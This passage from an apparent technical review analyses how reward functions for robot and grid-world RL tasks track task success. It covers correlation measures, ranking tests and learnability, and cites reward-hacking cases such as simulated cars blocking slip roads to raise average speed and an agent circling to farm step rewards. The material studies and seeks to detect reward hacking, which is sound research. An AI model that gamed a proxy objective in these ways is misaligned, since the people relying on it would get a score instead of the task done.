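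The policy trained on the single-shot Slide reward succeeded in 14% of test episodes, and the one trained on the refined reward succeeded in 64%. The random choice of 100 test episodes could shift these rates by about 7 and 9 points respectively, which is too little to explain the gap. Random variation in training could explain part of it, but it would take repeated runs to tell how much.

Yuan and Huang conclude that a policy could optimise the first reward without reliably solving the task, because the reward is nearly as high when the puck comes close to the target as when it arrives. To check this with an invented example, suppose that the puck starts 40 cm from the target, takes 10 steps to slide into place at an average distance of 25 cm from the target, and lies still for the other 40 steps. The table leaves out the small penalty for large actions. Its last column shows the rewards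 for the same episodes if Slide used the PickAndPlace formula.

| Episode | Success check | Distance reward | Reward with completion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm never hits the puck | no | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Puck stops 6 cm from the target | no | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Puck stops 3 cm from the target | yes | −3.7 | +37.5 |
| Same, but the arm strikes four steps later | yes | −5.2 | +31.9 |

With the same start and timing, the success scores only 1.2 points higher than the near miss. Moving the puck from 40 cm to 6 cm earns the robot 15.1 points, so the near miss gets about 93% of the improvement in score that the success does. The action penalty can shrink the difference further. An action consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, so ‖a‖ is at most 2, and a robot that took the largest possible actions throughout would lose one point over the episode.

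Two explanations of the 14% are consistent with these numbers. One is proxy optimisation, as Yuan and Huang suggest. On this explanation, the policy learned to send the puck roughly to the right place, which raised its reward, and aiming better would have added little more. Their training curves fit this explanation, since several of the rewards they tested rose by similar amounts on Slide while the final success rates differed widely.

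The other explanation is that training was incomplete. A policy that fully maximised this reward would put the puck on the target, provided that an accurate shot takes no longer than a careless one. A policy that succeeds 14% of the time may not have learned to aim, because the 1.2 points for accuracy were hard to detect among larger differences in reward. In the example, a delay of four steps, or 0.16 seconds, lowers the reward by 1.5 points. The randomness that soft actor-critic encourages adds to the problem, because a slightly harder or softer hit can move the puck's resting place by several centimetres.

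The choice between them depends partly on how long an accurate shot takes. If it needs a backswing four steps longer, the last row of the table applies. The hurried near miss then scores higher than the success, and more training would make the policy hurry. If an accurate shot takes no longer, the success scores higher and more training should help. Yuan and Huang don't report when the arm struck the puck or where the puck came to rest, although both would be easy to record in the 100 test episodes.

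The success rate rose after refinement, but the refined reward could have either corrected the ranking or merely strengthened the incentive. Yuan and Huang don't print the refined reward, so readers can't check which. They also report that return and success were only weakly correlated under the first reward, but that correlation depends on the mix of episodes as well as on the reward function.

The evidence for proxy optimisation in this report is therefore weaker than Yuan and Huang suggest. They expected reward hacking to be common but found only one clear case, the single-shot Slide reward, or none if the second explanation is right. The forward-step reward in DoorKey is much stronger evidence, because the arithmetic shows that moving in a wide enough circle earns more reward than solving the task.

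A completion bonus would help under either explanation. With the PickAndPlace formula, the gap between the near miss and the success in the table grows from 1.2 to 42.4, and the late success scores far above the near miss. The bonus doesn't help a robot whose puck never stops within 5 cm of the target, because beyond that distance the two formulas guide the robot in almost the same way. A policy that already succeeds 14% of the time would receive the bonus often enough to learn from it.

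If the code gave a single large bonus when the puck first came within 5 cm of the target, a puck that shot across the target and off the other side would earn it as well. Giving a bonus at every step rewards the robot more when the puck stays near the target. This doesn't recreate the DoorKey problem, because every Fetch episode lasts 50 steps whatever the robot does. Even so, the PickAndPlace policy trained with such a bonus succeeded in only 37% of its test episodes.

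## Measuring whether reward tracks success

Comparing return and success episode by episode shows whether the robot scores highest when it does the task or just as well when it fails. A reward curve and a success rate don't show this. Yuan and Huang calculated the correlation between return and success across episodes for the two Fetch tasks. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but several things besides the quality of the reward can change the result.

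### Computing the correlation

The engineer freezes the policy, runs it for a number of evaluation episodes (Yuan and Huang used 100) and records two numbers for each. One is the return R, added up from the reward function that trained the policy. The other is S, which is 1 if the episode passes the success check and 0 if it doesn't. The reward-success correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two:

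r = corr(R, S) = cov(R, S) / (σ_R σ_S).

The covariance, cov, is positive when high returns tend to go with success. Dividing it by the standard deviations of R and S keeps r between −1 and 1 and ensures that multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change r.

If r is close to 1, successes score well above failures and the returns vary little otherwise. If r is close to 0, the two groups have similar average returns. A negative r means failures scored higher on average. The DoorKey reward for stepping forward would produce a negative r, because an agent that walks round a three-by-six rectangle until the time limit collects about 10 points before discounting, compared with about 1.4 for an agent that solves the puzzle in 30 steps.

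Plotting the returns of the successes and the failures as two rows of dots on the same axis also helps, because two groups that overlap everywhere can have the same r as two groups that are separate except for a few failures with very high returns. Those failures are the episodes to watch on video, since training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

Yuan and Huang report the correlation (r) between reward and success for policies they trained on single-shot and refined rewards. On PickAndPlace, r was 0.88 for the single-shot reward and 0.96 for the refined one. On Slide, it rose from 0.28 to 0.87. They cite the 0.28 as evidence of proxy optimisation and the rise as evidence that refinement repaired the reward.

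The choice of test episodes can't explain a difference that large. For 100 episodes, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.09 to 0.45 for the first Slide value and 0.81 to 0.91 for the second. These ranges don't account for variation between training runs.

### How the success rate changes r

The success rate also rose from 14% to 64% between the two Slide measurements, and r depends on the success rate even when the reward separates successes from failures equally well.

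Let p be the success rate, M₁ the mean return of the successes and M₀ the mean return of the failures. Because S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and its covariance with the return is p(1−p)(M₁ − M₀). Putting these into the definition gives

r = (M₁ − M₀)√(p(1−p)) / σ_R.

The variance of all the returns is the variance within the two groups plus a part that comes from the gap between them:

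σ_R² = σ² + p(1−p)(M₁ − M₀)².

Here σ² is the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by the number of episodes in each. Now let d = (M₁ − M₀)/σ, the gap between the group means measured in within-group standard deviations. Substituting gives

r = d√(p(1−p)) / √(1 + d²p(1−p)).

With d = 2, the correlation r is 0.71 at a success rate of 50%, 0.57 at 14% and 0.36 at 4%. The formula gives the same r for p and 1 − p, so r is also 0.36 at 96%. The correlation can therefore fall as a policy becomes nearly perfect, even though nothing is wrong with its reward.

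An engineer who knows r and p can solve the formula for d:

d = r / √(p(1−p)(1−r²)).

The last two columns of this table are calculations from Yuan and Huang's figures, not results that they report.

| Task and reward | Success rate | r | d | r at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide, single-shot | 14% | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Slide, refined | 64% | 0.87 | 3.7 | 0.88 |
| PickAndPlace, single-shot | 37% | 0.88 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
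| PickAndPlace, refined | 52% | 0.96 | 6.9 | 0.96 |

For Slide, the success rate explains little of the difference. A gap of 3.7 would still give r = 0.79 at 14% success, and a gap of 0.8 would give only r = 0.37 at 64%. Both figures assume the spread within each group would not change with the success rate.

The table also shows that r changes little near its upper limit. On PickAndPlace, r rose only from 0.88 to 0.96 while the gap between the groups nearly doubled.

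However, Yuan and Huang trained a new policy on each reward function, so both the reward function and the policy differ between the rows for each task. A higher r could come from a better reward function or from a policy whose failures are easier to tell from its successes. Scoring the same 100 saved episodes with both reward functions would separate the two explanations without further training, but Yuan and Huang don't report doing this.

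### Too few successes, or a bonus for success

If no episode succeeds, S never varies and the formula divides by zero. This happened in two of Yuan and Huang's other runs on Slide, and their table gives no correlation for either. A script that fills in 0 for the missing value would make the reward look unrelated to success, when the correlation is actually undefined.

We can compute r from a handful of successes, but it isn't reliable. With three successes in 100 episodes, M₁ is the average of only three returns, so one unusual episode can shift it a lot. The value of r can still be high, and Yuan and Huang report 0.99 for a policy that succeeded 3% of the time.

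A completion bonus raises r differently, by putting the success check inside the reward. If half of all episodes succeed, successes have an average return of −5 and failures −6, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, then d is 0.5 and r is 0.24. Adding 10 points to the return of every success raises d to 5.5 and r to 0.94, even though the robot's movements do not change.

The higher value of r is accurate, because the new reward does rank successes above failures. But it doesn't show that the rest of the reward guides the robot towards success, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the success check, because R and S would both contain it. Computing r again without the bonus shows how much the other terms contribute. Eureka's reward functions already return each component separately, so for them this takes almost no extra work.

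Yuan and Huang's single-shot reward for PickAndPlace had a completion bonus and the one for Slide didn't, so part of the difference in r (0.88 versus 0.28) comes from the bonus. A bonus may also affect the comparison within Slide. If GPT-4o added one when it refined that reward, r would have jumped even without better guidance for the arm. Their report doesn't include the refined code, so readers can't tell whether the rise to 0.87 came from a bonus or from better guidance.

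### Episodes that start at different distances

Starting positions vary in the Fetch tasks, so a reward based on distance depends partly on luck. A robot that starts close to the target loses less reward at every step. The four invented episodes below each last 50 steps, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target.

| Start | What happens | Return | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|
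| 10 cm | Object never moves | −5.0 | no |
| 10 cm | Object reaches 2 cm after 20 steps | −2.2 | yes |
| 40 cm | Object never moves | −20.0 | no |
| 40 cm | Object reaches 2 cm after 20 steps | −6.7 | yes |

The robot that does nothing from a 10 cm start scores higher than the one that delivers the object from a 40 cm start. If all four kinds of episode are equally common, the correlation r between reward and success is 0.59, but it is 1 within the near starts and within the far starts. The reward ranks success above failure whenever two robots start from the same distance, and r falls only because the calculation mixes the easy near starts with the hard far ones.

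Grouping episodes by starting distance removes most of this effect. So does running each policy several times from the same saved starting positions and comparing the returns within each position.

Potential-based shaping can cause the same trouble. If the potential is minus the distance in metres, and is set to zero at the end, shaping adds 0.4 to the discounted return of an episode that starts at 40 cm and 0.1 to one that starts at 10 cm, whatever the robot does. The best policy stays the same, but r can change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. For tasks that never end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of any two patterns of behaviour if and only if both start from the same distribution of states.

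For these reasons, 0.28 probably understates how well the single-shot Slide reward ranks episodes. That reward is based almost entirely on distance and has no bonus to outweigh differences in starting position. Yuan and Huang don't report where the episodes started, so the size of the effect is unknown. The positive value still means that successes scored higher than failures on average. Incomplete training would explain that at least as well as a reward that favours failure.

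### Correlation under further training

A correlation between reward and task success describes only the episodes used to compute it. If the policy changes, it may reach situations where the reward no longer tracks success, even if r was high in earlier episodes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this fact. They start from a base policy, such as a model of how people normally drive. A proxy reward R̃ is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if

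corr(R̃(s, a), R(s, a)) = r > 0

over the states s and actions a that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic on a motorway. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed. With ordinary human driving the two rise together, because traffic moves fast when the road is clear. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the slip roads. This raised the average speed by letting cars already on the motorway move freely, while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38.

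Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, a language model trained on a learned reward, and a small grid world. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. After a policy was trained on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward dropped below the base policy's level.

They also prove how far a correlation can be trusted once the policy changes. Measure each gain relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

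true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The term χ² (chi-squared) compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. It is zero if they match, and it grows quickly as the trained policy spends more time where the base policy rarely went. If the proxy has risen by one standard deviation and r = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true improvement as long as χ² is below about 5.3. With r = 0.3, the limit is about 1.1. If the trained policy reaches a state that the base policy never visited, there is no guarantee at any r below 1.

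Comparing the actions of two policies isn't enough to measure this distance. In the insulin simulation, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time these small differences took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation r with a given proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their training objective gives a weight of r to the proxy and √(1 − r²) to a penalty for departing from the base policy. These weights are 0.9 and 0.44 at r = 0.9, and 0.3 and 0.95 at r = 0.3. In states that the base policy never visits, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

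Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but it needs a value for r, and the true reward is hidden in their setting. They say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. An engineer with a success check can estimate r from episodes, but only for behaviour the robot has already shown.

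That estimate differs from the quantity in the theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues correlate rewards at individual steps under the base policy, whereas Yuan and Huang correlate whole episodes under the trained policy, so it would be a mistake to put 0.28 or 0.87 into the inequality.

The definition also fits poorly when a robot learns from scratch. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so there may be no successes to correlate the reward with. Nearly any trained policy does at least as well as an arm that moves at random, so a policy that succeeds 14% of the time wouldn't count as reward hacking. The definition is more useful when a working policy already exists and the question is whether further training on a new reward will make it worse.

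When training robots, it is useful to measure r more than once, because a series would show whether r was low from the start or fell as training went on. Yuan and Huang tested their policies every 100,000 steps but give correlations only for the last test. The gap d is better to track than r, because r also changes with the success rate. If d shrinks while the return rises, the policy may be learning to score in ways that don't involve the task.

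### Correlation with a human-written reward

Eureka also reports correlations, but they compare two rewards and don't involve a success check. For each of the nine tasks in one of their benchmarks, Ma and colleagues took every step from a training run on a Eureka reward, calculated what the human-written reward would have been at the same step, and correlated the two.

Most of the Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones yet led to better policies, and a few that correlated negatively still did much better. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from ideal on those tasks, which leaves more room for improvement. They measured the correlations to test whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten reward code it might have seen before, and the weak correlations are evidence that it hadn't.

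Two sensible rewards can disagree from step to step even if both favour the same behaviour. For the success from 40 cm in the table above, suppose one reward is minus the object's distance to the target, and the other is how much closer the object gets at each step. The second reward is highest while the object is moving, when the first is still fairly low. It is zero once the object is near the target, when the first is highest. Over the 50 steps, their correlation is about −0.2, although both would rank this episode above one in which the object never moved.

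Correlation with an older reward is therefore a poor test of a new one. Rejecting rewards with low correlation would have discarded some of Eureka's best results, and a copy of a flawed human reward would correlate perfectly with the original while having the same flaws.

### Ranking episodes instead

Another way to test a reward is to pair every successful episode with every failed one and find the share of pairs in which the successful episode has the higher return. This share doesn't depend on the success rate. If the returns in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of d = 2 gives a share of 92%, whether the policy succeeds 50% of the time or 4%. On the same assumption, Yuan and Huang's figures for Slide imply a share of about 72% before refinement and more than 99% after it.

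Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use a test of this kind to avoid wasted training. Their system, CARD, trains a policy on the language model's first reward and saves the episodes. When the model rewrites the reward, CARD recalculates the saved episodes' returns with the new code. It calls a reward order-preserving if the lowest-scoring success beats the highest-scoring failure:

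min over successes (return / length) > max over failures (return / length).

One odd episode could break this rule, so in practice Sun and colleagues require only that more than 80% of successful episodes outscore failed ones. If the new reward falls short, CARD skips training and sends the language model the result and details of two episodes.

On a simulated door-unlocking task, the language model first revised the reward function using ordinary training feedback, which made no difference. For the second revision, the model was also told that successful episodes should score higher than failed ones, and it added a large bonus for completing the task. The success rate then rose considerably, but the model had also changed two other terms, so the bonus may not explain all of the improvement. A completion bonus is also the easiest way to pass the ranking test, for the same reason that it raises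 r.

CARD divides each return by the episode's length because successful episodes often end early, which gives long failures more time to collect reward. But training maximises the total return, not the average per step. Under the DoorKey reward for stepping forward, walking round the rectangle for 640 steps has a discounted return of 1.6, or 0.0025 per step. Solving the puzzle in 30 steps has a discounted return of 1.1, or 0.037 per step. The solution has a much higher average, so CARD's test would accept a reward that taught the agent to walk in circles. Comparing the totals would reveal the problem.

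The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, is a more general ranking measure. It compares the order that a reward gives with the order that a person prefers, so it works even if nobody can write a success check. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one episode. For a set of pairs, let P be the number that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the pairs that are tied only for the person. The coefficient is

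(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

The measure is 1 when the reward function's preferences agree completely with a person's and −1 when they disagree completely. An engineer with a success check can use the check in place of the person, counting every success as preferable to every failure.

Rankings ignore the size of the differences between scores. In one of the earlier examples, the single-shot Slide reward gave −3.7 for a success and −4.9 for a near miss. A ranking test would count that pair as correct. It would do the same if the success had scored +37.5, although that higher score would give the robot a far stronger incentive to aim well.

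Muslimani and colleagues partly solve this by ranking probability distributions over trajectories as well as single trajectories. In their example, a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This orders the three outcomes sensibly, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten and drives safely on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather leave the car parked ranks one of the six pairs among these four options differently from the reward, and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

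In a test of the coefficient, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small test problem known for misleading reward designers. They picked rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they could see the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions, and 82% of them preferred having it. The study shows that the coefficient can help people choose, but it was small, covered one simple problem, and did not test how well the coefficient works for robot arms.

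The number of comparisons also matters. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the coefficient to a racing game, shows that a reward's coefficient on a set of preferences reliably predicts the preferences between trained policies only when the set is large enough. The test used 400 preferences, but the search for rewards had collected only ten per round, for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little. A success check makes comparisons much easier to collect. The 14 successes and 86 failures of the single-shot Slide policy form 1,204 pairs, though they come from the same 100 episodes and carry much less information than 1,204 separate comparisons would.

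The source of the trajectories also matters. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests rewards on trajectories from successive stages of training, all with the same starting state. This avoids the problem of unequal starts and includes both clumsy and skilled behaviour. But the policies that produced those trajectories were trained on the true reward, so training did not push them to exploit flaws in the reward under test. A reward could rank all the trajectories correctly and still have a loophole that a robot would find only by training on it. To catch such a loophole, an engineer has to train a policy at least briefly on the new reward and add the resulting episodes to the test set.

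## Telling a wrong reward from one that cannot be learned from

A robot can fail at a task even when its reward ranks success far above failure. Two policies that Yuan and Huang trained on Fetch PickAndPlace succeeded in only 3% and 4% of test episodes, although the correlation between return and success was close to 1 for both. With the refined reward alone, the arm succeeded 52% of the time.

The two policies came from attempts to make model-written rewards safer. In one, the robot received the lowest score from three reward functions that the language model had written. In the other, Yuan and Huang subtracted penalties for rough movement. They also tried KL regularisation, which keeps the policy close to an earlier one. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and then r.

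| Training reward | PickAndPlace | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Refined reward alone | 52%, 0.96 | 64%, 0.87 |
| Minimum of three rewards | 4%, 0.97 | 52%, 0.79 |
| Penalties, weight 0.1 | 27%, 0.97 | 47%, 0.87 |
| Penalties, weight 1 | 3%, 0.99 | 62%, 0.82 |
| Penalties, weight 10 | 3%, 0.99 | 0%, undefined |
| KL regularisation, β = 0.01 | 93%, 0.72 | 58%, 0.87 |
| KL regularisation, β = 0.1 | 17%, 0.97 | 6%, 0.75 |
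| KL regularisation, β = 1.0 | 4%, 0.99 | 0%, undefined |

Yuan and Huang conclude that a reward can be aligned with the task and still be too conservative or too sparse to learn from. Such rewards exist, but it is less clear whether the rewards they examined were among them.

### Taking the minimum of three rewards

Using the minimum is meant to stop the robot from exploiting a flaw in one function. A behaviour that does so will probably score low on the other two, and the robot receives the lowest score. But a robot that does the task correctly also has to score well on all three.

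Suppose that three reward functions each give minus the block's distance to the target in metres, or a bonus of 1 instead when the function's conditions are met. The first function requires only that the block is within 5 cm of the target. The second also requires the block to be almost still, and the third requires the gripper's fingers to be open. An arm that holds the block steady 3 cm from the target gets 1 from each of the first two functions and −0.03 from the third. If the target is in the air, the block falls when the fingers open, so the arm can hardly ever earn the third function's bonus.

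Taking the minimum of the reward functions' scores can also hide partial progress. Suppose one function starts at −0.4 and rises as the gripper approaches the block, while another stays at −0.9 until the block leaves the table. The minimum stays at −0.9 as the gripper moves closer, so the robot gets no credit for approaching the block, which it has to do before it can lift it.

Yuan and Huang don't print the three functions or report how well a policy trained on each would have done. The 4% could therefore come from combining three good rewards or from including a single bad one.

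### Penalties for rough movement

The penalised reward is

r_safe = r − c · Σ max(0, vᵢ − τᵢ)².

Each vᵢ is a measured quantity, such as the size of the action, and τᵢ is the limit above which the penalty starts. The weight c sets the strength of the penalties. Yuan and Huang also penalised jerk (here, the change in the action from one step to the next), the block's speed and acceleration, dropping the block and slamming it onto the table.

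A robot that is learning to grasp does many of these things. It bumps into the block, corrects its position, closes its fingers too early and drops what it has picked up. Even if the reward for a finished delivery would outweigh the penalties, the robot is penalized for many failed attempts before it completes one.

In an invented example, the block starts 30 cm from the target. An arm that stays still for all 50 steps has a return of −15. A successful arm takes 25 steps to bring the block to the target, and the block is on average 20 cm away during those steps. The arm then gets a bonus of 1 for each of the remaining 25 steps, so its return is −5 + 25 = +20. When c = 1, any attempt loses 10 points to the penalty, whether or not it succeeds.

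| Weight c | Arm keeps still | Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Trying pays if attempts succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −15 | +20 | 0% of the time |
| 0.1 | −15 | −16 | +19 | 3% of the time |
| 1 | −15 | −25 | +10 | 29% of the time |
| 10 | −15 | −115 | −80 | never |

At c = 1, success still has the highest return, so the reward is aligned. But a policy early in training that succeeds once in a hundred attempts earns a higher return by keeping still, and if it keeps still it never improves. At c = 10, the reward is wrong, because a perfect delivery scores less than doing nothing.

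The success rates on PickAndPlace fit this pattern, falling from 52% without penalties to 27% at a weight of 0.1 and 3% at a weight of 1. But at a weight of 1, the policy also exceeded the limit on action size in 59.2% of steps, compared with 15.5% for the refined reward alone. This doesn't fit the pattern, because an arm that had become too cautious would have exceeded the limit less often.

The same policy exceeded the jerk limit in only 0.1% of steps, so its actions were often large but hardly changed from one step to the next. Pushing steadily in one direction would produce both figures. The formula squares the excess, so an action 0.1 above the limit loses only 0.01 points. Training may also have gone so badly that the policy didn't learn to avoid this penalty, even though it could have done so by keeping still.

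### What three or four successes can show

With success rates of 3% and 4%, each value of r depends on three or four successful episodes. The values are also surprisingly high. An r of 0.99 at a 3% success rate means that the average returns of successes and failures were 41 within-group standard deviations apart, according to the formula that relates r to the success rate. For the refined reward alone, the gap was 6.9.

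A gap that large probably requires a big completion bonus at every step. The three successes must also have earned nearly the same return, as one would expect if the block was already at the target when each episode began. Such similar returns are unlikely if the arm carried the block there and arrived at a different time in each episode.

The simulation seems to allow the block to start at the target. According to the Farama Foundation's page on PickAndPlace, the simulation picks the horizontal positions of both from the same 30 cm square, and the page describes no rule against such a start. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) discarded these starts in an earlier version of the task.

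The sampling rules on Farama's page imply that about 7% of targets at table height would be within 5 cm of the block from the start. If half of all targets are at table height, an arm that never touches the block would pass the success check in about 3.7% of episodes. The page doesn't give the share of targets at table height, but the four lowest success rates on PickAndPlace were 3%, 3%, 4% and 4%.

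The results on Slide fit the same explanation. The target is beyond the arm's reach, so the puck should almost never start on it, and the two runs that collapsed scored 0%.

If these successes did come from lucky starts, an r of 0.99 shows that the reward gives a high score to a block that lies at the target throughout, but not that it would do the same for a block that the arm picks up and carries there. Yuan and Huang don't report whether the block moved in the successful episodes. Their videos of the penalised policies show failed grasps and incomplete deliveries, so the arm did sometimes touch the block.

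### Aligned rewards that robots can't learn from

Even a perfect reward is of little use if the robot almost never earns it. Yuan and Huang's 500,000 training steps amount to 10,000 episodes of 50 steps. If the arm delivers the block by accident once in a thousand episodes, it will succeed about ten times in all of training. If the minimum of three rewards gives the bonus in only a fifth of those cases, the arm will receive it in about two episodes.

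Hindsight experience replay creates extra successes by moving the target to wherever the block ended up, which should help. But the copied episode earns the bonus only if it satisfies all three functions, and moving the target doesn't remove a penalty for moving the arm too fast.

Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced hindsight replay, tested it on a small puzzle. An agent flips one of n switches at each step, trying to match a target pattern, and receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will practically never find the right one. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches, and adding hindsight replay raised that to 50. The reward was aligned with the task in both cases, but beyond 13 switches the agent could learn from it only when the training method made use of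 failed attempts.

The same researchers trained a simulated Fetch arm on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place, using deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an older relative of soft actor-critic. With a sparse reward, DDPG solved none of the tasks alone but solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight replay. The test was easier than Yuan and Huang's because an attempt counted as a success if the object was within 7 cm of the target in pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 cm in sliding. Half the pick-and-place training episodes also began with the block in the gripper, although the researchers later found this unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

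The choice of substitute targets also mattered. Sliding came close to perfect only when the substitutes were positions that the puck reached later in the same episode. Other choices, such as the puck's final position alone, were less successful with the same reward and learning algorithm.

Dense rewards based on distance failed on all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. Knocking the box away from the target lowered the score, so an arm that couldn't yet control the box scored higher by leaving it alone. The penalties in the invented example above would have the same effect.

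*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on the published Fetch tasks, with five training runs for each setting. This time DDPG with hindsight replay learned from dense rewards, but it learned better from sparse ones. Without hindsight replay, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from.

Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage of sparse rewards. The critic, the network that predicts future return, only has to tell success from failure, whereas with a dense reward it has to predict exact distances. A dense reward also encourages the robot to move the object straight towards the target, even when getting a firm grip first would work better.

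They trained on PickAndPlace for 4.75 million steps, 9.5 times as long as Yuan and Huang, so the policies that Yuan and Huang trained on the minimum or with penalties might have improved with more training. Short training can't be the whole explanation, since training on the refined reward alone reached 52% in the same number of steps.

Work on longer tasks also shows that success depends on the training method as well as the reward. *LEACL* (2026) combines a language model with an automatic curriculum, a schedule that adjusts the difficulty of what the robot practises. Using only sparse rewards for completion, it did significantly better on four of five manipulation tasks than LEAGUE, a method with dense shaping rewards. Sparse rewards without the curriculum did far worse. According to the paper, dense rewards often led to movements that made some progress but were too imprecise to finish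 the task.

Anyone who calls a reward learnable therefore has to name the algorithm and the training budget. The final success rate is also a coarse measure of learnability. Wang and colleagues counted how many episodes an agent needed to reach 80% success. In both sizes of DoorKey, agents needed fewer episodes with rewards that a language model had refined than with hand-written ones. This count excludes the short training runs used to refine the rewards.

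### KL regularisation

KL regularisation towards a reference policy that had learned from a sparse reward gave the highest success rate on PickAndPlace, 93%, when the penalty was weak (β = 0.01). Stronger penalties gave some of the lowest rates, 17% at β = 0.1 and 4% at β = 1.0.

The single-shot PickAndPlace reward shows roughly how strong these penalties are. It is 1 when the block is at the target, and otherwise minus the block's distance from the target in metres. If the KL divergence at a step is 1, the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.01 points, the same as the reward lost by moving the block 1 cm further away. At β = 1.0 the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the reward for having the block at the target. The refined reward may use a different scale.

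At β = 0.01, r was only 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the refined reward alone. Much of this drop reflects the rise in success rate from 52% to 93%, which would have lowered r to about 0.87 even if the gap between successes and failures had stayed at 6.9 standard deviations. The rest of the drop implies that the gap narrowed to 4.1 standard deviations, which still separates the two groups well. Only seven episodes failed, so one or two failures with high returns could account for this narrowing.

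An engineer who chose between rewards by r alone would have rejected the policy that succeeded 93% of the time and kept one that succeeded 3% of the time.

A large β should make the trained policy behave much like the reference policy, so if the reference were good at the task, the trained policy should be too. Yet with a large β, the trained policy succeeded 4% of the time on PickAndPlace and never on Slide. Either the reference rarely succeeded, or the penalty disrupted training in some other way. Yuan and Huang don't report the reference's success rate.

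Yuan and Huang say the penalty discourages large departures from behaviour known to solve the task. That explains the 93% only if the reference could already do the task at least some of the time. The result could also be partly luck, since they don't report repeated training runs.

### Why Slide was less sensitive

On Slide, taking the minimum of three rewards still gave 52% success, and penalties with a weight of 1 gave 62%. Yuan and Huang suggest that smooth movement suits this task better. The arm keeps its gripper closed and only has to hit the puck well, without the repeated contact and correction that grasping needs.

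This is plausible, but the individual numbers are less reliable than they look. Success rates of 64%, 62% and 58% are too close to tell apart with 100 test episodes each. The weakest penalty also gave a lower success rate (47%) than the middle one (62%), the opposite of what we would expect if stronger penalties make learning harder. Differences between training runs could explain this. The drop to 0% at the strongest penalty is too large to be explained by the choice of test episodes.

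### Scoring a known success

The correlation r describes only what the trained policy did. A more direct test is to score an episode known to be successful with the reward function that produced the failing policy, then compare that score with the policy's own return from the same starting position.

The successful episode can come from another policy, a person controlling the arm, or a movement an engineer programmed. The simulator has to save everything the reward function uses, including speeds and actions. Scoring the episode then takes seconds and needs no further training.

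If the known success scores higher than the policy's episode, training has failed to find a higher-scoring behaviour. If it scores lower, the reward ranks the policy's failure above that success. In the penalty example, at a weight of 1, the success scores +10 and the motionless arm −15, so the problem is learning. At a weight of 10, the success scores −80, below the motionless arm's score, so the reward itself is wrong.

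Sun and colleagues give an example from CARD, their system for revising rewards, in which a robot has to lift a cube. Under one model-written reward, a successful episode had a return of about −170 over 104 steps, while a failed episode had a return of about −33, although it lasted 200 steps. The reward was wrong because the success scored lower both in total and per step (−1.64, compared with −0.17). The successful episode had lost many points early on and earned its reward for lifting the cube only at the end. In response, the language model made the lifting reward much larger.

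Neither outcome is conclusive. A known success may score badly because it was slow or clumsy, and a faster or smoother one might score higher than the policy. Engineers should therefore score several successes and use the highest-scoring one. If even that scores lower than a failure, the reward very likely needs changing.

If a known success scores higher than the policy's own episode, the policy hasn't found the best behaviour under the reward. But the best behaviour might still be a loophole that neither episode uses. Early in training, for example, an agent on DoorKey may wander about and earn very little from the reward for forward steps, so a solution would outscore it. If the agent later learns to walk in circles, its return rises well above that of a solution. The comparison is therefore worth repeating as training continues.

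The score should include everything in the training objective, including any KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. A successful episode can earn more reward than the policy's episode and still score lower once that penalty is subtracted.

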